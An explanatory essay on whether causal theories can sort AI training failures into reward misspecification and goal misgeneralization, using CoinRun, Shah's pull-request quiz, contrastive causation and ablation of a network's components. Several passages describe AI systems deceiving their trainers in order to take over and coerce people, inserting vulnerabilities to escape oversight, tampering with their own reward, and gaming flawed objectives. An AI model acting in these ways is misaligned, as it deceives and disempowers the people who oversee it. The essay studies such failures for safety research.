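Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't predict the drop in the user's responsibility when the AI system is split into a language model and a tool. The user, the model and the tool are links in one chain, so the hack depends on each of them, and each has responsibility 1 however many links the chain has. Carro and Lagnado compare the drop to earlier findings that people hold each party less responsible when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. But their participants didn't see the user as redundant. Asked how likely the hack would have been without the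 user, they gave an average of 41 when the AI system was a single unit and 31 when it was in two parts, so the split made the user look, if anything, more necessary.

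## The case against sorting failures by cause

Every theory so far assumes that it makes sense to ask which part of the training caused a failure. Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued in January 2023 that the two categories most often used to answer this question are confused, and that researchers should stop trying to fit every failure into one or the other.

Alignment researchers use *outer misalignment* for cases where the training objective differs from what they wanted, and *inner misalignment* for cases where the trained system pursues something other than the training objective. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which is about trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. In that paper, the training algorithm is the outer optimizer and the model is the inner one. Many writers now apply the terms to any trained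 system, using outer misalignment to mean reward misspecification and inner misalignment to mean goal misgeneralization. In that usage, the CoinRun agent is an example of inner misalignment.

### The pull-request quiz

Shah gave two short stories to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and asked whether each described an outer failure, an inner failure or something ambiguous. In the less detailed story, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. When programmers judge a pull request useful, they merge it into the code and the system gets a reward. Their judgement is always correct during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

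The deception story adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, because it was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority called the bare story outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the deception story inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the deception story only adds information to the bare story. Anyone sure that the deception story is an inner failure has to call the bare story either inner or ambiguous.

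Shah suspects that people respond to whichever part of the story they hear. The bare story is mostly about the training process, and the deception story is mostly about the model's thinking. But nearly every failure involves both a training process that produced a bad policy and harm done by that policy, so this distinction can't sort failures. The but-for test can't sort them by naming the policy as a cause, for the same reason. Another guess is that people treat deliberate deception as the mark of an inner failure. Shah thinks this is also a poor category, because the AI system deceives people in the vast majority of catastrophic scenarios.

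More charitably, the researchers may have assumed that the bare story left out nothing important, or thought deception improbable. Shah doubts both explanations, although one commenter did argue that the bare story was ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure, because deception was improbable. The quiz was also small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. It is decent evidence that quick labels are unreliable, but a careful definition might still work.

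### Three ways to define the labels

One definition compares the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they build the system with, and the objective revealed by what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

Shah argues that the design objective in the pull-request stories is unclear even to someone who knows everything that happened. It might be how well the code does its job in a programmer's opinion, which the system on the farms is not pursuing, so the failure is inner. But it might also be the probability that a programmer merges the code. The system is pursuing that very effectively, so the failure is outer. To choose between them, we have to decide what rewards the programmers would have given on the farms, a situation that never came up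 in training. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward function is a piece of code, and people agree on what it gives for a coin in a new place. Ngo acknowledges the same problem with the simplest definition in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, under which the misbehaviour is scored with the original reward function. When deployment is very different from training, there may be many reasonable ways to extend that function.

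Another definition considers only the feedback the system actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. The advantage is that each label corresponds to a repair, since developers can fix bad feedback by changing the feedback process and bad generalization by training on more varied situations.

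It doesn't settle what counts as bad feedback, though. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and no others, both stories are inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful code. If good feedback must also reward the right reasons, the programmers gave bad feedback in the deception story, since they rewarded code that the system had written to trick them. The deception story is then an outer failure, the opposite of the label that almost everyone in the quiz gave it, and the bare story becomes ambiguous.

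A commenter defended the version that judges only outputs. On this view, both stories are inner failures, because the system was never rewarded in training for doing something its programmers did not want. Shah accepted this as a workable definition, but objected that most failures will be a complicated mix, and that the definition does not specify how many pieces of bad feedback turn an inner failure into an outer one.

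John Wentworth argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that if training fully optimizes its objective, any failure in new situations is an outer alignment failure. A policy that does perfectly in training and badly in deployment shows that the training set-up did not capture what the designers wanted. By that argument CoinRun is an outer failure, because an agent that runs to the wall collects the coin in every training level. One critic replied that training can never be identical to deployment, so practically every problem would count as outer. After a long exchange, Wentworth concluded that his opponents counted errors of generalization as inner failures more or less by definition, while he had counted them as outer. The two sides agreed about what happens in such a failure and disagreed only about whether "inner" or "outer" covers the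 training distribution.

Shah's remaining candidate is Ngo's causal definition, which classifies a failure by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases primarily caused it. He thinks this improves on the others as an intuitive guide because it allows for mixtures. But he finds it hard to make precise, because failures often have no single root cause.

### Dividing up a plan

Shah concludes that researchers don't need a classification of failures. He thinks the distinction is useful for structuring a plan to build an aligned system. In his example, developers decide what counts as good feedback and create a process that gives it for any action in any situation. Then they search for new situations in which the system would act badly. They correct this behavior by adding those situations to the training or by changing the network's architecture, and with it the inductive bias.

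Creating the feedback process roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and searching for new situations roughly corresponds to inner alignment. But if good feedback has to reward the right reasons, then examining the system's thinking for deception is part of the feedback process, although researchers have traditionally treated it as part of inner alignment. Shah would therefore avoid both terms, even in plans, and talk instead about the quality of the feedback, the data distribution, or the facts that a model knows and its overseers don't.

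Alex Turner objects to the usual plan itself. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice of his essay, summarises that plan. Developers capture what they want very accurately in a loss function (the score that training tries to minimise), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Shah's plan avoids at least part of this objection because it requires only that the system not act badly, not that it care about the feedback.

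Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn as brains do, still uses the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment. In *The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026, a system is outer-aligned if its reward function matches the designer's intentions, and inner-aligned if it values plans according to the reward they would really bring. He points out that a system that predicted rewards perfectly would find it very appealing to hack into its own reward signal. A system that did not see the appeal would be making a wrong prediction and so would be inner-misaligned by definition, which means that better inner alignment is sometimes bad.

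Byrnes considers the distinction an excellent starting point but does not expect outer and inner alignment to have separate solutions. Methods for reading a network's internals, for instance, might help with both. He also warns that the classification can break down when the reward depends on what the system is thinking. Shah's example of feedback that rewards the right reasons is one such reward.

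### Listing every fault

Some people responded to mixed failures by naming all the faults. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), a final project for an introductory AI safety course, draws on Ngo and Shah and recommends checking the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm in every case.

Its main example is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents. The hiders learned to exploit a glitch in the game's physics and throw a ramp, which the seekers needed to win, out of the play area. People usually call this reward misspecification, since the hiders earned reward for it and a better reward function could have punished it. But the designers could also have fixed the glitch, so the project attributes the failure to the environment as well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly describes the line between flawed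 rewards and loose environments in reward hacking generally as "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints define the task together. Still, flawed rewards usually call for changing what the agent is rewarded for, and loose environments for changing the environment.

For CoinRun, the project suggests that the designers might have given more reward for reaching the coin quickly, varied the levels, and made the coin's pixels more prominent to the agent. A causal test would probably rule out the lack of a speed bonus as a cause of the failure. The coin was always at the wall during training, so the bonus would have rewarded running to the wall as much as seeking the coin, and there is no obvious reason why the agent would have learned to seek the coin instead. Always putting the coin at the wall, however, was a cause. A more prominent coin might have changed which goal the agent found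 easier to learn, and if so, the way the agent saw the coin was a cause too.

The project's author also had doubts. The advice to "fix all the things" might seem obvious to an experienced engineer, and the list could always grow because no training environment is ever complete. A system that deliberately deceives its trainers also had no clear place on it. A commenter objected that a list of faults does not divide up the work of making AI safe. A good division would name problems that are each easier than the whole and that, if all were solved, would make AI safe. The labels "outer" and "inner" might be useless for describing a classifier that learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead of finding tanks, yet still be useful in a plan for making AI safe.

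That is a fair criticism of the list as a research agenda. It matters less to someone investigating a past failure, who needs to know which changes would have prevented it. Their answer doesn't have to divide up the whole field's work.

### Causes without a root cause

Shah's objection to sorting by root cause does not apply to theories of actual causation, because none of them requires identifying a root cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the flawed reward and the learner's bias in case 2 are each a cause, or part of one, and applying the definition does not require deciding which was primary.

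If the hiders in the hide-and-seek game throw the ramp away only when the glitch exists and the reward does not penalize using it, then the glitch and the missing penalty are both but-for causes. People disagree over whether this is a reward problem or an environment problem because they are looking for a single cause when there are two.

Even the failures that Shah considers clear have several causes. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Shah calls this clearly an instance of specification gaming, meaning that the agent exploited a flawed objective. Byrnes mentions two possible repairs, rewarding the boat for passing waypoints and deleting the green blocks from the environment. If either would have worked, the reward and the blocks were both but-for causes. Calling the failure "specification gaming"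 singles out the reward, perhaps because the designers' mistake seems to lie there, but this is a judgement about fault, which the causal structure does not contain.

### What the theories need first

Shah's objections to the other two definitions still count against the causal approach. Investigators have to decide whether the reward was flawed before they can test whether it caused a failure, and in the pull-request stories that depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, R is 0, as in CoinRun. If the system's reasons count too, R is 1 in the deception story. Halpern and Pearl's definition uses whichever value the investigator enters and can't correct it.

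Since the small model records the reward only as right or wrong, it also needs a cut-off for the number of wrong ratings. *Outer vs inner misalignment* has the same difficulty with systems that keep learning after deployment. Ngo suggests blaming the later rewards if better ones could easily have changed the system's goals. He asks whether "easily" means 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates and replies that a spectrum can be useful without a boundary. A causal model can also avoid a cut-off by replacing the right-or-wrong variable with the share of wrong ratings, but the investigator then has to choose which smaller share to compare with the actual share.

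The quiz also shows that a causal verdict can depend on facts an investigator may not have. Suppose the system in the bare story learned to get its code merged. If the developers had also trained it on simulated situations where it could force people to merge code, and penalised it for doing so, it would probably have learned something else. In that case the one-sided training distribution was a but-for cause, as in CoinRun. Suppose instead that the system was deceiving its trainers. It would have behaved well in the simulations too, as long as it could tell them from real situations. The more varied training would then have changed nothing, so the training distribution was not a but-for cause.

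The bare story therefore fits both histories. A causal analysis shows what information is missing, which the outer and inner labels did not do for the researchers in the quiz, but it can't supply that information. Shah points out that we don't currently understand how AI systems reason internally. To find the missing information, an investigator would have to look inside the network or test whether the system behaves differently when it believes nobody is training it.

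### Failures with both faults

Researchers now commonly accept that the two faults can occur together. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes incorrect inputs to training, such as a flawed reward, from flawed "cognition" that arises in other ways, such as through inductive biases. But it says the two "may not be clearly separable".

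In a later version of the paper's pull-request example, a system's reward depends on how many of its pull requests the developers deploy, even if they have subtle faults. The system learns the goal of getting code deployed instead of writing good code, and once it has more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code unsupervised. The paper lists the faulty reward under incorrect inputs and the long-term goal under flawed cognition. But both can be causes in the same chain, because the reward helped to produce the goal and the goal produced the behaviour.

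It also cites an experiment in which models trained in environments that allowed minor exploits, such as flattering the user, occasionally later tampered with their own code to change their reward. The paper attributes this to a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, in which the early environments rewarded small exploits and the models went on to a much more serious one.

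In deceptive alignment, a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and disempowers people to achieve it. According to the paper, this requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and improved capability. If all three are necessary, each is a but-for cause whenever deceptive alignment occurs. Shah's deception story looks like a counterexample, since the programmers in it judged every pull request correctly. It fits the paper's account only if a specification that rewards good code written for bad reasons also counts as flawed, a question the quiz left open.

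The paper still uses the two categories to estimate risk. It describes specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid. Its least certain estimate is whether goal misgeneralization will produce harmful long-term goals, which it rates from very unlikely to plausible. These estimates cover how often each ingredient will occur, so they don't require deciding which ingredient to blame for any particular failure.

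Byrnes later proposed another distinction in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where goal misgeneralization occurs when training fails to update a system's desires and specification gaming occurs when training updates them but makes them worse. Both descriptions fit case 3, where the agent learned to run to the wall because of the flawed reward and the later phase failed to correct it. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only the reward is a cause of that habit, unless more varied levels would have made the agent unlearn it.

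Public assessments of AI risk still mostly treat the two faults as alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents them as separate sources of misalignment and uses CoinRun to illustrate goal misgeneralization. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in the general-purpose systems of the time. That finding depends on sorting failures by cause, which Shah and colleagues could not do for InstructGPT's shoplifting tips. If many failures are like that one, the scarcity of evidence could mean either that misgeneralization is rare or that nobody has been able to identify it.

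## How the choice of contrast case changes the verdict

Anyone who asks whether a reward function caused a failure is comparing it with some other reward function. The comparison looks simple in the small model because each variable has only two values. Real developers could have done many other things, and whether their actual choice counts as a cause can depend on which alternative, or *contrast case*, an investigator has in mind.

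### This rather than that

In *Causal Contextualism*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer describes a train switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" takes it slowly to the station, and "express" takes it there quickly. Somebody sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Whether this setting caused them to arrive depends on the alternative. It did if the switch would otherwise have been on broken, but if the switch would have been on express, the setting affected only how fast they arrived.

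Schaffer concludes that a causal claim has four parts instead of two. He proposed this in a 2005 paper, "Contrastive Causation", and Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, give the general form:

c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*

Here c and e are the events that happened, and c\* and e\* are alternatives to them. Roughly, the claim is true if e\* would have occurred had c\* occurred.

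The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists simpler versions, in which only the cause or only the effect has an alternative. The train example shows why Schaffer wants both. Setting the switch to local rather than express caused a slow arrival rather than a fast one, but setting it to local rather than broken did not, because no one would have arrived faster on the broken track.

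The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the cause, but it doesn't specify what would have replaced the cause. Weber and De Bal discuss Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. If he had not been napping, he might have been watching the water, or he might have gone to smoke a cigarette. The boy would probably have lived only if the lifeguard had been watching. Schaffer argues that courts already deal with this by comparing the defendant's conduct with lawful conduct, and the victim's outcome with a better one.

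A causal claim need not name the alternative when every alternative gives the same answer. Weber and De Bal use the example of coat colour in guinea pigs. Animals with the gene pair BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. The pair bb causes a white coat whichever other pair we compare it with. But BB causes a black coat only in comparison with bb, since a Bb animal would be black too.

### The CoinRun agent under several contrasts

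In case 1 the reward was right and the coin lay at the wall in every training level. After somebody moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the wall. It might instead have fetched the coin, or stumbled about until it died or got stuck.

The outcome therefore needs its own contrast. Schaffer makes a similar point with the tennis player John McEnroe, whose tension caused him to serve awkwardly but did not cause him to serve.

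The reward has at least four alternatives worth comparing:

- The developers could have paid for reaching the wall. On the training levels, the agent would have earned the same scores as before, because the coin and the wall were in the same place.
- They could have kept the right reward and added a fine for running past the coin. The agent can't run past a coin that has a wall behind it, so the fine would never have been applied. With the same starting weights and the same random numbers, the two training runs would have been identical.
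- They could have used a reward that reads the network's internal states and pays only agents that are after the coin. If the reading worked, this would have taught the agent to seek the coin even on the original levels.
- They could have paid for nothing at all. The learning algorithm would then have had nothing to reinforce, and the agent would have stayed clumsy.

The training data also has more than one alternative. The developers could have moved the coin in so few levels that the agent would still have learned to run to the wall, or they could have moved it in every level.

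| What the developers did | Alternative | What the agent would have done | Cause of running to the wall rather than fetching the coin? | Cause of running to the wall rather than stumbling about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for the coin | Pay for the wall | Run to the wall | no | no |
| Paid for the coin | Add a fine for running past the coin | Run to the wall | no | no |
| Paid for the coin | Add a reward that reads internal states | Fetch the coin, if the reading works | yes | no |
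| Paid for the coin | Pay for nothing | Stumble about | no | yes |
| Put the coin at the wall in every level | Move it in a handful of levels | Run to the wall | no | no |
| Put the coin at the wall in every level | Move it in every level | Fetch the coin | yes | no |

Some verdicts are better supported than others. Retraining experiments support the last row, and the row on the fine follows from how training works. The row on internal states is a guess, because it assumes a method of reading those states that may not exist. Langosco and colleagues could tell what their agent's critic assigned value to only by comparing level ends that had a coin with level ends that didn't, and the original training levels didn't allow that comparison.

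Whether the deployment situation is a cause also depends on how the outcome is worded. Moving the coin caused the agent to miss it, but did not cause the agent to run to the wall, because the agent would have run there anyway.

Compared with a reward for reaching the wall, or with no reward at all, the right reward did not cause the agent to go to the wall rather than the coin. The reward did make the agent skilful, and the agent used that skill to reach the wall, so someone might still blame the reward for the failure. But a clumsy agent would have missed the coin too, so the failure depended on the agent using its skill to reach the wall instead of the coin.

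*A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) discusses a well-known example. A terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off, so he presses the button with his left forefinger. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the left-handed press caused the explosion, but few people would say that the bite caused the explosion. Schaffer's explanation is that we switch alternatives between the two steps, comparing the left-handed press first with a right-handed one and then with walking away. Montminy and Russo think the example shows that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. The argument against the reward fails on either account.

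"Varied levels" is also too vague as a contrast. Robert Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternative effects, or none is. Some sets of varied levels would have prevented the failure and others would not, so by his standard it is not well defined whether one-sided rather than varied levels caused it. An investigator has to specify how varied the levels must be, since 1 per cent was not enough to prevent the failure in the corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

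### Rewards that training never gave

The same reasoning applies to any reward the agent never received. Training changes the weights in response to the rewards the agent gets, so a reward it would have received in some other situation has no effect on the weights and can't be a cause of the policy.

Every situation the agent met during training counts, including those it met before it could play well. In a game without a wall behind the coin, the agent might run past the coin a few times early in training and incur the fine. The fine could then affect what it learned, even if the agent never incurred it after training.

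Shah and Ngo raised a different objection, that we may not know what reward a system would have received in a new situation. We can often find out by running the reward function's code, querying a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), or asking the human raters. In CoinRun, the code gives no reward for reaching the wall when the coin is elsewhere, but this had no influence on the agent because it never encountered such a level in training.

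This is a problem for definitions that classify a failure by scoring it with the training reward. Suppose one developer's code rewards reaching the coin and another's rewards reaching the wall. Both train with the same random seed on levels where the coin is always at the wall, and they end up with the same agent. Somebody then moves the coin, and the agent runs to the wall. The first developer's code gives this no reward, so the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The second developer's code gives it full reward, so the failure counts as reward misspecification. The same things happened in both training runs, so the labels can't be describing what caused the agent's behaviour.

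The developers can use the labels to tell which repair will work. If both now train on varied levels, the one who rewards getting the coin gets an agent that fetches it, but the one who rewards reaching the wall still gets an agent that runs there. In the small model, when D = 0, P = 0 if R = 0 and P = 1 if R = 1. Rewards the agent never received in training start to matter once a developer adds situations in which the reward function would give them.

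They also expose a gap in case 2, in which the reward function rewards reaching the wall and the levels are one-sided. If the coin is at the wall in every level, the flawed reward function gives the same scores the correct one would have given, so it can't be a separate route to wall-running. The equation P = R or (D and B) is right about case 2 only if the flawed function gave different scores somewhere in training, for instance by giving points for every step to the right. Case 3 has no such gap if the coin's position varied during the opening phase. An investigator who finds a mistake in a reward function should therefore check whether the mistake ever changed a score.

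### Who picks the alternative

Schaffer thinks that the context of a conversation determines the relevant alternatives. After a car accident, an engineer may say that the poor road conditions caused it, while a detective denies this and blames the drunk driver. Schaffer argues that both can be speaking truly, because they have different alternatives in mind. The usual reply is that the road was a cause and the detective merely finds it irrelevant. But the detective denies that it was a cause, and people don't normally deny a truth because it is irrelevant.

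If he is right, two teams could name different causes of the CoinRun failure without contradicting each other. A team that takes the reward as given will name the levels, and a team developing ways to read a network's goals may name the reward.

Montminy and Russo reject this. They think that the circumstances of the case and general human norms determine which alternatives are relevant, whoever is talking. On their test, one event causes another if at least one relevant alternative to the first would have led to something significantly different. The relevant alternatives always include the event not happening at all, and everything between that and what actually happened. If a poisoner put 10 milligrams in the coffee, they include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none.

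This account gives a single verdict on the one-sided levels. They caused the failure because mixing in some share of varied levels would have prevented it, even though a smaller share would have made no difference. The account also counts the correct reward as a cause of running to the wall, because an agent with no reward would have stumbled about instead. But the comparison with no reward doesn't make the reward a cause of missing the coin, since a stumbling agent would have missed it too. So even on this account, an investigator has to say which outcome she is explaining.

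### Normality

Halpern and Pearl's definition resembles Montminy and Russo's test in one respect. It asks only whether some alternative value of the candidate would have prevented the outcome, so the verdict depends on which values the investigator lists. Suppose R can also be 2, for a reward that reads the agent's internal states and reliably teaches it to seek the coin. Setting R to 2 in case 1 gives:

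P = 0

F = 0 and 1 = 0

The failure disappears, so the right reward is now a but-for cause of it. The training run is the same as before, and only the list of possible rewards is longer.

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, complain that existing definitions count far too many causes in this way. In their example, a robot pushes a block across a table in a room full of other objects. Every object counts as a cause of the block's movement, however far away it is, because it could have been in the block's way and stopped it. A standard example in philosophy has the same structure. If your flowers die because you didn't water them, the Queen of England also counts as a cause, because she could have watered them and did not.

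Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, deal with such cases by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. Each complete assignment of values to the variables, which they call a world, gets a whole number. A normal world gets 0, and stranger worlds get higher numbers. When we test a candidate cause, we may use an alternative only if it holds in some world that is at least as normal as the actual one:

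rank of the alternative world ≤ rank of the actual world

In one example, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. A definition that doesn't rank worlds by normality would count the antidote as a cause of his survival, because his life would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. But people don't normally poison coffee, so the world with poison is less normal than the actual one. The definition with ranks therefore excludes that world, and the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

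If we take the moved coin in CoinRun as given, we can rank the possible training set-ups by how abnormal they are. A reward that reads internal states gets a rank of 3, because such rewards are far from normal practice. The levels are harder to rank, because "normal" can mean usual or good practice. If it means usual, the actual world gets 0 and any world with varied levels gets 1, because anyone who uses the original game as it comes will train on one-sided levels. Varied levels are then less normal than the actual ones, so we can't use them as an alternative, and the one-sided levels are not a cause. If it means good practice, developers should train an agent on the situations it will meet later, so the actual world gets 1, a world with varied levels gets 0, and the one-sided levels are a cause.

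Both rankings keep the right reward from being a cause, as we wanted. But the ranking by usual practice also keeps the levels from being causes, even though they were the obvious thing to repair. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge the danger that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that would support the claim.

They think that psychology and law limit this freedom, because both offer evidence about which norms people use. In one experiment they describe, a department let administrative assistants, but not professors, take pens from its office. When both took pens, people were more likely to name the professor as the cause of what followed. Similarly, the law may count a seat belt that breaks in a crash as a cause of a death if the belt fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard, the law blames the circumstances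 of the crash. Developers have no comparable standard for how varied training levels should be, so the seat-belt approach can't yet give a reason to prefer either ranking.

Halpern and Hitchcock's later paper, *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), treats such disagreement as something a theory should represent. If a neighbour fails to water their flowers and the flowers die in hot, dry weather, some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others also count the neighbour's failure. They can agree about what would have happened in every case and still disagree about the cause, because they rank the alternatives differently. The paper also allows one event to be more of a cause than another. On this view, one-sided levels could be more of a cause of the CoinRun failure than the absence of a reward that reads goals, and a developer would not have to rule out the missing reward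 as a cause.

Chuck and colleagues want to avoid ranking by hand, because nobody can list and rank every state of a complicated environment. Their remedy is to divide the possible states into regions according to what the outcome depends on there. In one part of the robot's world, the block's position depends only on the robot. In another, where an obstacle is close enough to block the push, it depends on the obstacle too. An obstacle can count as a cause only if the actual state lies in a region where obstacles matter. To prevent an investigator from putting every state in the second kind of region, they choose the division that minimises

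the sum, over all regions, of (number of states in the region) × (number of variables the outcome depends on there)

They also built a method that learns the division from data. One neural network chooses which variables to keep in each state, and another predicts the outcome from those variables alone. The method keeps as few variables as it can while still predicting well. They tested it in nine simulated settings where they knew when one thing had affected another. In a game of pushing a block among obstacles, it made mistakes 13 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the best of three rival methods. In a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout, the error rates were 3.6 and 10 per cent. In one artificial setting, where each variable was a list of 20 numbers, the best rival came within 0.3 percentage points of it. Without careful tuning, the method could also end up classifying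 nothing as a cause, or everything.

This remedy suits events inside a game better than the failure of a training run. For the CoinRun question, each "state" would be a complete training set-up, with its reward, levels and learner. Chuck and colleagues generated 100,000 states for each of their artificial settings, and few developers could afford that many training runs. The method also treats all states as equally likely. Choosing which training set-ups to include, and how many of each kind, would therefore determine which ones count as rare, much as ranking them by hand would.

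### Whether two developers could settle on one model

Halpern defends letting the verdict depend on the model because this moves the dispute "to the right arena", where people argue about which model better represents the parts of the world they care about. He notes that lawyers do this all the time.

Suppose one developer wrote the CoinRun reward, another made the levels, and each wants to show that the other's work caused the failure. They can settle much of this dispute. Once they have chosen the variables and their values, they cannot also choose the equations, which describe what would happen if somebody changed a variable. Schaffer agrees with Halpern and Hitchcock about this. In principle, the developers could test each row of the table by training another agent.

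Halpern and Hitchcock also give some rules for choosing the variables:

- Each variable needs enough values to express the differences that matter. If the outcome is only "gets the coin" or "misses it", the model can't distinguish a skilful agent that runs to the wall from one that falls into lava.
- Different variables must not describe logically related events. Saying "hello" does not cause someone to say "hello" loudly. Similarly, if the outcome is that the agent runs to the wall, it explains very little to name a policy of running to the wall as the cause.
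- Every alternative must lead to some value of the outcome. A man's birth is not a cause of his dying just before he turns 80 if the model's only other outcome is that he lives on, because someone who was never born does neither. For the same reason, a model whose only outcomes are running to the wall and fetching the coin can't include "no reward at all" as an alternative.
- The verdict should stop changing as the modeller adds variables. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that new variables change it only when they add a new path between causes and effects. The variables H and G in case 3 did this, because they let the early phase of training block the later one.

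These rules would exclude some self-serving models. For example, the developer who wrote the reward could not leave H and G out of case 3 to shift some of the blame onto the levels.

The rules don't decide which alternatives are fair to consider. The developer who made the levels might say that she used the game as it came, and that nobody had moved the coin before. Her colleague might answer that any careful developer would have varied the coin's position. They could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about this, because they are arguing about what she should have done. Halpern rightly replies that such arguments belong in the choice of causal model. But more training runs can't settle which of two accurate models to use, so the developers would also need an agreed standard of good practice.

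If there is no such standard, investigators can at least report the comparison they made. They should list the variables and the values each could have taken, name the alternative to the supposed cause, and describe what the system would have done instead. If they ruled out some alternatives as abnormal, they should say which ones and why. For CoinRun, an investigator might report that they considered the reward, the levels, the learner's bias and the deployment situation, and found that placing the coin at the wall in every training level, rather than at random in every level, caused the agent to run to the wall rather than fetch the coin.

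## Backup components inside a trained network

The learned policy is a but-for cause of nearly every failure, so an engineer repairing a system will want to know which part of the policy produced the failure. The CoinRun model treats the policy as a single variable, but a real policy is a network with thousands of parts or more. Some of those parts may be able to stand in for others, as the flawed reward and the one-sided levels do in cases 2 and 3.

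In one way, a trained network suits theories of actual causation better than a training run does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a structural causal model, in which the input text supplies the exogenous variables and everything the network computes from it is endogenous. The weights fix every equation, so an investigator can compute the result of any intervention without a new training run.

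### Switching off and replacing components

Most of the experiments use language models, which predict the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of neurons. Each head and each block adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word.

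*Ablation* means switching off one component and watching the effect, which applies the but-for test to that component. The investigator replaces the component's output with zero, its average output, or its output on unrelated text.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its output on another chosen text. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". An investigator saves one component's output on the plural text and inserts it while the model reads the singular text. If the model's preference for "is" shrinks, that component affects the choice. Patching also works in reverse. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes garbling the words "Space Needle" in a prompt and then restoring the original internal states one by one to see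 which bring back the answer "Seattle".

### Heads that take over

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute most to writing "Mary" into the output. When the researchers switched them off, other heads wrote it instead.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads hide the contribution of the main heads. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads reduces this margin to 2.29, so by the but-for test they seem to account for only about a tenth of it. But removing them also raises the direct contribution of eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their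 separate effects.

They also ran a test very close to the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, removing the three main heads and freezing the eight backups at their outputs in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been sustaining it. It didn't fall to zero, so these eight heads are only part of the explanation.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-weight model answering factual prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The compensation was only partial, and most other attention layers hardly changed. Dropout is an obvious reason for backups to develop, because it switches off random parts of a network during training. The developers had not used it on this model, so backups can evidently form without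 it.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller argues that ablation, like any but-for test, systematically misses redundant causes, such as two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. He counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and thinks ablation in these cases finds the main component but misses the backup until the main one is removed. He is right when the backup is partial, as in GPT-2. If the backup is complete, removing the main component doesn't change the output either, so the test misses both components, as it missed the reward in case 3.

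His remedy is to patch in both directions, and a little algebra shows why this helps. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the two directions formally. Take two components that are each enough for a behaviour:

Y = A or B

Both are 1 on the original text and 0 on an altered one. The two directions then give:

Altering A in the original run: Y = 0 or 1 = 1, so the effect is 1 − 1 = 0

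Restoring A in the altered run: Y = 1 or 0 = 1, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1

The difference of −1 is an interaction, because A's effect depends on the state of B. Most studies use the first direction, so their scores for redundant components are too low. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this is why the backup heads in GPT-2 look unimportant. Restoring, in contrast, gives scores that are too low for components that only work together. If Y = A AND B, restoring A alone doesn't change Y. The GPT-2 heads that detect a repeated name scored near zero when restored, because they matter only when other heads are also active.

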